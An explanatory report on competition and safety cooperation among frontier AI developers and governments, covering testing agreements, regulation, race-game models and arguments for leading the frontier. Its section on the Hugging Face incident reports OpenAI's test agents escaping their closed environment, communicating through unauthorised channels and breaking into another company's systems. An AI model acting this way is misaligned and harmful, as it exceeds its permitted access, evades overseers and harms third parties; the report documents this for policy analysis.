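# How AI companies and governments cooperate on safety while the companies compete

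## The developers, the governments and what they cooperate on

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Five American firms make up most of the group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They sell similar products to many of the same customers, and each tries to release a better model before the others do. Since 2023 most of these firms have also promised governments that they will develop such models safely, which in practice means testing them for dangerous abilities, sharing the results with officials, and protecting the models from theft and misuse.

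Developers need the same staff, computers and time for safety work as for racing their rivals. A developer that delays a finished model for more tests misses out on sales, and a rival may release something better before the tests are over. Competitive pressure is the loss of customers, capital, staff or technical lead that a developer expects if it spends more time or money on safety than its rivals. Few people deny that this pressure exists, but there is disagreement about which promises, contracts and laws can remain effective despite it.

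### The companies and what they compete for

OpenAI, a San Francisco company run by Sam Altman, released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022 and sells its GPT models to consumers, businesses and governments. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. Amodei is its chief executive, and its models are called Claude. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let anyone download its Llama models for years, but it offers its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as a service. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok and now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX, so some reports from late 2026 list SpaceX or "SpaceXAI" instead. Microsoft, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia supply the group with computing power and capital, and they appear in several of the same agreements.

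Governments also buy AI companies' models. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns.

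In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for stock market listings to raise capital, and the listings could break records. The Associated Press reported this in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, along with OpenAI's statement that it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. Staff move between the firms and take their knowledge with them, and they can also leave in protest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both firms, resigned that month, warning that both were gambling with lives. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* places his resignation at the start of a week of public alarm.

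A technical lead is easier to measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024 and became the first of 17 new leaders through June 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for 98 days, the longest since GPT-4.

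The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead "changed hands 17 times" and describes this record as a sign of much fiercer competition. However, Epoch AI counted models, not companies, so some of these changes were between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini in December 2024, and the two models together led for 194 days. GPT-5 Pro, also from OpenAI, replaced GPT-5 after 61 days with a score only half a point higher (150.5 against 150.0) and a margin of error of several points on each score.

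The scores are better evidence of how close the race is. In Epoch AI's data to June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, effectively a tie. Muse Spark, at 154.6, roughly matched what OpenAI had reached with GPT-5.2 Pro four months earlier. Grok 4.3 Beta, from April 2026, scored slightly below GPT-5, from August 2025. Based on these scores, OpenAI or Anthropic could easily lose first place by delaying two or three months, but would probably stay in the leading group.

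Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The companies competing for the lead therefore all answer to the same national government, which could in principle bind them with a single law. But the gap is short enough that fear of losing to China weighs on any American proposal to slow down.

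### The public bodies

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models, mainly for national security risks. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and under the commerce secretary's direction it serves as the industry's point of contact in government, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, runs similar tests and publishes research. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. American states also write their own laws. California adopted one for frontier developers in 2025, and in September 2026 its governor signed two more bills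 that, according to AI Central, created the first state framework for independent AI auditing.

CAISI and AISI depend largely on the developers' consent for access to unreleased models. The United States also has no AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in September 2026 that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts of a serious AI incident. They proposed a federal body modeled on the board, with the power to compel documents and testimony, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*.

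### Four kinds of cooperation

Forms of cooperation differ in whether the law requires them and whether a company works with a government or with its rivals.

CAISI, a government body, has voluntary testing agreements with individual AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. The agreements provide for pre-deployment testing, in which government staff examine a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before the public can use it. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that CAISI may also test models after release, and that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers can use these versions to see what the underlying model can do without safeguards. The terms of the agreements can change with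 political priorities. MeriTalk reported that CAISI renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the priorities of the Trump administration.

Under the AI Act, a developer that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models in the European Union must evaluate it, assess and reduce its most serious risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A company that breaches these rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In late summer 2026, American federal law lagged behind EU law on incident reporting. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, complained that companies still chose whether to disclose failures to contain their AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

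Rivals also make arrangements with one another. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) on 29 September 2026 agreed to meet regularly and develop industry standards, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. On 3 December they met officials to set dates for putting it into practice, according to CNA (2026). Because the companies made these promises at the White House, the Accord is also an arrangement with the government. The promises are public but voluntary, and no statute requires them or sets a penalty for breaking them. Membership also differs between arrangements. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI, but its chief executive attended the signing of the Accord and did not sign. Meta signed the Accord but does not appear in CAISI's announcements of 2024 and May 2026.

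Rival developers sometimes cooperate through an outside organization. According to The Decoder, the *Frontier Risk Report* by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, documented dozens of incidents of AI agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and to open the most serious ones to independent investigators. Such an arrangement lets developers learn from each other's failures without showing each other their models.

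Few laws oblige competing AI developers to help each other. The AI Act comes closest by requiring developers to give technical documentation to companies that build products on their models, including some companies that compete with them. REACH, the European Union's 2006 chemicals regulation, goes further by requiring companies that register the same substance to share the results of tests on vertebrate animals, so that nobody repeats the tests. Competition law tends to discourage cooperation between AI companies, since an agreement among rivals to slow down can look like a cartel. Amodei has therefore proposed that the US government grant the leading developers waivers.

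### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, with their usual safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. They escaped the closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, exchanged information through unauthorised channels, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that there was no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents'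 behaviour. According to The Indian Express, the nonprofits' researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices and could cover only one week of the two months of events. OpenAI's own report revealed that the company had missed several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted. Arguments for binding rules, which had rested largely on what models might one day do, could now cite a case of external harm, meaning damage from an AI system to people who are neither its developer nor its customers. The company responsible had been making voluntary commitments since 2023. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) concluded that enforceable standards must replace voluntary risk management. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot" and accepted that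 the company might have to pace capabilities, that is, slow their growth so that safeguards can keep up. By November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists these inquiries and objects to talk of "rogue" agents because it draws attention away from the decisions of OpenAI's managers.

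### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
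| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers |
| February 2026 | Anthropic narrows the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model |
| 5 May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with CAISI |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the Accord |
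| 3 December 2026 | The signatories and US officials set dates for carrying out the Accord |

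## Why developers that value safety may still cut it

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI said it was concerned that the late stages of AI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites this line and warns of a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because its rivals do or may. Companies can end up in such a race even if none of them wants it. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not cooperating, though all would do better if all cooperated.

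### A two-company example

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are each about to finish a similar AI model. Each can be careful and spend three more months on tests, or be fast and release the model now. The table gives Alder's payoff in each case. The payoff covers everything Alder's managers care about, including their wish not to harm anyone. Birch is in the same position.

| | Birch is careful | Birch is fast |
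|---|---|---|
| Alder is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Alder is fast | 4 | 1 |

If Birch is careful, Alder gets a payoff of 3 for being careful too and 4 for going fast, because it wins customers while Birch is still testing. If Birch goes fast, Alder gets 0 for being careful and 1 for going fast. Going fast is therefore better for Alder whatever Birch does. The same is true for Birch, so both go fast and get 1, when they could each have had 3 by being careful. Alder can't fix this alone, because if it switches to testing while Birch stays fast, its payoff drops from 1 to 0.

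Now suppose that a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that goes fast. Against a careful rival, a company that goes fast gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by being careful. Against a fast rival, it gets −1 instead of 1, which is less than the 0 it would get by being careful. Being careful is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. Both companies test their models and get 3, and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would work, because in both columns of the table, going fast gives a company exactly 1 more than being careful.

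### Conditions for cooperation

The example is one case of a general table in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). The three researchers, all at OpenAI at the time, used the table to work out when AI companies will cooperate. They count a company as cooperating if it keeps its safety work at an acceptable level, even if it competes in every other way.

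Let p be the probability, in a company's own estimate, that its rival will be careful. The company should then be careful if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff when both are careful, b when it alone is careful, c when it alone is fast, and d when both are fast. In the example these are 3, 0, 4 and 1. A company is more likely to be careful if it expects the same of its rival (high trust), if both gain a lot from mutual care (shared upside), if it loses little by being careful alone (low exposure), if it gains little by going fast alone (low advantage), and if both suffer when both go fast (shared downside).

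OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, illustrates some of these conditions with older industries. A company that departs from the standard for USB connectors gains no advantage, since its product won't fit most devices. Electronics makers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so none had to fear a rival that kept using lead. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged trust in the whole industry, American nuclear companies created and paid for a private body to inspect their plants. OpenAI says AI companies could build trust by disclosing what they spend on safety, committing publicly to a high standard and developing safety benchmarks together.

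Trust doesn't help Alder and Birch, however, because going fast pays each company 1 more whether or not its rival is careful. If going fast against a careful rival paid only 2, perhaps because customers dislike untested models, a company would do better to be careful whenever it thought its rival was more likely than not to be careful. In a single encounter, promises and transparency can therefore work only once something else has made it unprofitable to exploit a careful rival. Companies that meet repeatedly have a further reason to cooperate, since a rival can retaliate.

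Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real companies have more than two options, because they can take varying degrees of care. A company may also cut safety without realising it, and its rivals may not be able to tell whether it has kept an agreement.

### How much safety a racing team gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

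A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. For n teams, these effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at total safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, enmity e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, the safety level falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, and μ still at 1, both take every precaution.

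Knowing more about rivals' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. In the model, when every team knows how strong the others are, the strongest team only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, and its safety level equals the gap between them divided by e. In the example with two teams and e = 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. The smaller the leader's advantage, the fewer precautions it can take without falling behind. Frontier developers know roughly where they stand because they all publish scores on the same benchmarks, and in Epoch AI's data OpenAI and Anthropic were practically level in mid-2026. This result is consistent with the advice to build trust through transparency, because that advice concerns information about spending on safety rather than capability.

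Armstrong and colleagues assume a race with a finish line and one winner. Askell and colleagues consider this speculative and suggest that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. The frequent changes at the top of the rankings since 2024 look more like a perpetual race. Such a race still pressures companies to cut safety, but a company that loses one round can come back in the next, so each loss should matter less.

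### A shared danger and a prize for speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a more detailed model to estimate how much faster developers move when they race than when they follow a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Three equal developers divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent. Each developer chooses what share to give capability research, and the larger the share, the sooner it finishes. Halving that share from 50 to 25 per cent delays the finish only from 18 months to about 22, because the supply of computing power doubles every six months regardless.

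Every month of the takeoff period carries some danger of catastrophe, such as humans losing control of an AI system. The danger grows as models become more capable and progress speeds up, and it shrinks as safety researchers learn more. The hazard is shared, because a catastrophe at any one developer wipes out the future value of all three. A developer that speeds up therefore endangers the other two, but it counts only its own potential loss.

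The developers also compete for a commercial prize, which a developer that finishes early is more likely, but not certain, to win. In Gan's baseline, a developer that finishes a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of the prize, compared with one third if all three finish together.

To compare these motives, Gan calculates the "value of a month", which is the amount of danger that one more month of delay removes. The unit is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. At a value of 1 per cent, a month's delay lowers this total by 0.01. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month reaches a certain hurdle:

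- Under a common rule that maximises the developers' joint payoff, the hurdle is 0.25 per cent, the monthly rate at which they discount future income.
- For three separate developers with no prize for speed, it is three times as high, 0.75 per cent, because each counts only a third of the loss that its speed may cause.
- With the prize, it is about 8.3 per cent. Most of the increase comes from the chance to take the prize from a rival.

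A racing developer thus turns down delays that remove a great deal of danger. The next table shows the consequences.

| Situation in the model | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers race, but speed matters half as much for the prize | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three separate developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
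| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger due to the prize for speed depends on the order of the steps. Removing the prize first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule, or about nine tenths of the gap. If each developer first had to count the full loss from its own speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the prize would then close only 39 per cent of the original gap. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent.

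Gan also examines what happens if one developer slows down alone. When it cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the level set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves. Gan presents this as a poor result, but the restrained developer is only one of three. If its rivals hadn't reacted, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61 per cent by the model's figures. One developer's restraint therefore reduces the danger roughly in line with its share of the industry, and the rivals' reaction helps a little. This is evidence against both the hope that a single company can set the pace for the rest and the claim that restraint is pointless because rivals will fill the gap. The rivals' reaction depends on the size of the prize, however, and with a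 smaller prize they may respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

### What the model takes for granted

The model takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the number of companies and an estimate of how far regulation would reduce the danger. Gan calls these figures judgments and the whole calibration illustrative. Gan also assumes the research share of 50 per cent, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers choose exactly this share. At that speed a month of delay is worth 8.3 per cent, while discounting and the neglect of rivals' losses account for only 0.75 per cent, so the contest has to make up the difference. Under these assumptions those two motives are too weak to explain such a fast race, but the calculation can't show that the contest drives real companies.

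Companies may instead race because they think the danger is small. Gan's calibration fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because developers then choose to spend more than half of their computing power on capability research even without a prize for speed. In surveys, AI researchers typically put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent, though these estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff. A manager who shared them might see no reason to slow down even if the company had no rivals. If the chance at full speed is 25 per cent, the calibration still works, but the contest explains less than half of the gap on average.

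It also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The danger is then so concentrated that hurrying through it greatly reduces exposure, and putting 50 per cent of computing power into research is not the best choice at any strength of contest. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, the developers race even harder, putting 95 per cent of their computing power into research.

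In the model, developers choose how fast to race but can't cut their safety budgets, and income from customers during the takeoff doesn't count towards their payoff. Gan also tests what happens if every developer has to spend 25 per cent on safety. The developers respond by racing faster, putting 75 per cent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. Gan concludes that the Accord's audits could lower the danger somewhat but wouldn't slow the race, because the Accord sets no limit on speed.

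### An experiment with human players

In these models the players calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put real people in a similar position in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level.

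However, winners could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the number of times the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often with a maximum risk of 90 per cent than with 60 per cent, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about equally often in both groups. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results. Most of their statistics point to more Unsafe play in that group, although a figure caption states the opposite.

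They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people played Unsafe more often after their rival had done so. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe. In the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

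The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the two most detailed regressions, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and the estimate applies to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. In the other regression, the effect was not significant. The search was exploratory, so both patterns need confirmation in a new experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading them as cause and effect, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

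The experiment had no group without a rival, so it can't show that competition itself made people less safe. The payoffs also differ from those of Alder and Birch. Two players who both chose Unsafe earned 2 points each per round, twice as much as two who both chose Safe, and the downside came only if there was a setback at the end. That setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI company's failures can also hurt its rivals and the public.

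### Customers, courts and governments

Critics of the race picture say it assumes the wrong payoffs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition doesn't always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. If customers pay more for a well-tested model, Alder may lose by going fast. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and often do better than the leader. Companies have little reason to cut safety for speed if speed brings little advantage.

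*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a case in which competition increases some safety spending. One company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency bears the losses, for example from a damaged reputation. An agency that makes its chatbot safer reduces these losses and can take business from its rivals. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The wish to take business from rivals leads to more safety here, rather than more speed as in Gan's model, because the firms bear the losses from their own accidents.

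This is only partly reassuring about frontier developers. They correspond to the supplier, which Tsoy finds may spend too little on safety because it receives only part of the benefit. The main version of Tsoy's model has a single supplier, so it can't be used to predict the effects of rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and concentrates on smaller failures that more training data can reduce.

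Customers have less reason to punish a developer for harm to other people than for harm to themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that help users make sexual images of people without their consent, which harms those people but gives the users what they wanted. Hugging Face was in a similar position to these victims when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, since it had no part in the test that went wrong.

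Liability can make developers pay for such external harm. Suppose going fast gives Alder a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident, and a court would make it pay damages of 20. This costs Alder 2 on average, the same as the regulator's penalty, so care becomes the better choice. But if Alder owns only 8, it can't pay more than that, so its expected cost falls to 0.8 and going fast is again worth more than care. Askell and colleagues raise this problem for catastrophic accidents, where the damage may exceed what any company or insurer can cover. They add that some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, are too diffuse for a court to assign to one company.

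Regulation can prevent harm before there is anyone to compensate. A government can impose fines or forbid the release of an untested model, which can't happen in a game with only two companies. Askell and colleagues think such pressure explains why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market first, don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept. They also give reasons why AI may be harder to regulate. Officials need detailed knowledge of a technology that even its makers don't fully understand, and companies can move to another country. Governments may also want their own companies to go faster, and in models of races between states, no higher authority can fine the players.

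### Applying the models to real companies

Many experts take the danger of an AI race seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, and they rated competitive dynamics among the five most severe. They estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe, such as one with more than a million deaths, within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were in late 2025. These figures are opinions, and the study didn't measure how competition affects AI companies' decisions.

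The models show that good intentions aren't enough. Alder's managers may care a great deal about safety, and the payoffs already include that concern, yet they still go fast. So even when a chief executive sincerely promises to be careful, we can't tell whether the company will keep the promise once a rival is about to overtake it. Askell and colleagues find it implausible that AI companies care only about profit, but they assume it in order to examine a bad case. They also worry that describing companies this way can be self-fulfilling, presumably because a company that expects its rivals to cut safety has more reason to cut it too.

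Nobody has measured the payoffs of real developers. If a company releases an AI system before its tests are complete, we can't use game-theoretic models to determine whether it was afraid of a rival or just considered the system safe enough. These two cases call for different policies. A common rule or a penalty would help a company that wants to be careful but fears losing its lead. A company that underestimates the danger needs better evidence, and it may resist the rule because it sees no problem to solve. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would need internal records of which tests the company planned, which it dropped, and what its managers knew at the time about their rivals' release dates.

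## The argument that a company must lead in order to make AI safer

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried about a race before they entered it. OpenAI put the worry into its Charter. Anthropic's founders said they had left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023. Both companies have justified building frontier models with roughly the same argument:

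1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. The danger depends on who builds it and how carefully.
3. Only a company at the frontier can do the relevant safety research, get a hearing from governments and set norms for its rivals.
4. The good that such a company does outweighs the harm it causes by speeding up the field.

A company that accepts all four claims has a reason to join the race and try to stay ahead. But if it is wrong about the fourth, it could make the world more dangerous even if it is right about the first three.

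### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons why safety researchers need frontier models. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to find out whether today's methods still work as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will require large models. Anthropic admitted that this research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began to release Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

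The other part of Anthropic's case is its influence on rivals. Amodei calls this the race to the top, in which one developer's safety practices push competitors to match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he presents it as a "middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it too fast. He argues that if careful companies refuse, people lose AI's benefits or authoritarian powers end up with it, but that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a careful company can succeed commercially.

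In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei explains how Anthropic is supposed to influence other AI companies. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

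Amodei bases his claim about the effect of recruits on his own experience of hiring, and he refers to a "practice X" rather than a particular case. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. If so, other companies may overestimate how much recruits care about the practice.

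Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that although a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, being ahead "also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that the strategy still works for a company that isn't in the lead, but less powerfully.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ

In its Charter, OpenAI says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This is close to Anthropic's third premise. But OpenAI also said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and help it instead, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). A typical condition would be a better-than-even chance that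 the project would succeed within two years.

Altman's principles of April 2026 contain no such clause, according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) starts from a different danger, that a few may hold most of the power in a future with advanced AI. OpenAI's answer is to give as many people as possible access to the technology. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman doesn't offer a market of competing providers as an alternative. One dominant company could in principle give everyone access, so OpenAI's version of the argument, unlike Anthropic's, doesn't need rivals to learn from its example.

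OpenAI also argues that releasing models early and gradually is safer, because society gets time to adapt and the company learns from real use while its models are still too weak to do great harm. It tried this approach in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages. Anthropic, by contrast, held back Claude in 2022 because it worried that a release could spur rivals on. Gradual release also works only if there is time to learn between releases, and competition shortens that time.

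Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts more weight on international institutions. In interviews he has proposed a joint research centre for AGI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a separate body to monitor dangerous projects. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* quotes a 2023 statement, endorsed by Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, says Hassabis also expressed support for Amodei's September proposal. If countries took the last steps towards AGI together, one company's lead and example would matter much less.

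### Whether someone else would build it

The first premise is plausible, since there are five American frontier developers and several Chinese companies are close behind. But a company could still delay the others by leaving the race. Romero thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that the rest will struggle to catch up. In Epoch AI's data, Meta and xAI were already months behind. So the larger a company's lead, the weaker its claim that leaving would change nothing. In Gan's model, a developer that slowed down alone also made a catastrophe less likely.

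In November 2026 two bloggers disagreed about whether companies should stop on their own. Scott Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants careful people to stay inside the companies. He fears that a campaign for companies to stop and employees to quit would leave the work to people who care less. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He adds that people who resign from major companies while raising the alarm get results. Their disagreement is partly about how likely a global agreement is, since Alexander's careful insiders matter more if one is unlikely.

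Other critics say that well-intentioned new companies have sped up the race. In *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Anthropic's 2023 document, one reader thought that releasing Claude would only intensify the arms race. In another discussion, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front, but not at the front, to avoid intensifying the race. The worry has some theoretical support. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know nothing of each other's capabilities tend to take fewer precautions as more teams join the race.

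Anthropic can reply that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Claude was still unavailable to the public, and Anthropic's restraint didn't stop the boom. This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't start the commercial race, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic has sped it up since. The leader in Epoch AI's index has changed much more often since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long period in first place. Nobody knows how quickly OpenAI would have released its later models without competition from Anthropic.

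### Whether the builder changes the danger

Amodei argues that developers can change how risky AI is, because they decide which safeguards to add, how carefully to train a model, how closely to study its inner workings, and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers make AI more dangerous and that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that good management and moderate caution will also be enough for far more capable systems.

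Anthropic's 2023 document is more cautious on this point and describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient, so it matters less who builds AI. In the intermediate one, safety takes a lot of work, and a careful developer can make a large difference. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe and nobody should build it, so Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and warn others. The second premise therefore supports building AI mainly in the intermediate scenario.

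In November 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out in time. Anthropic itself warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

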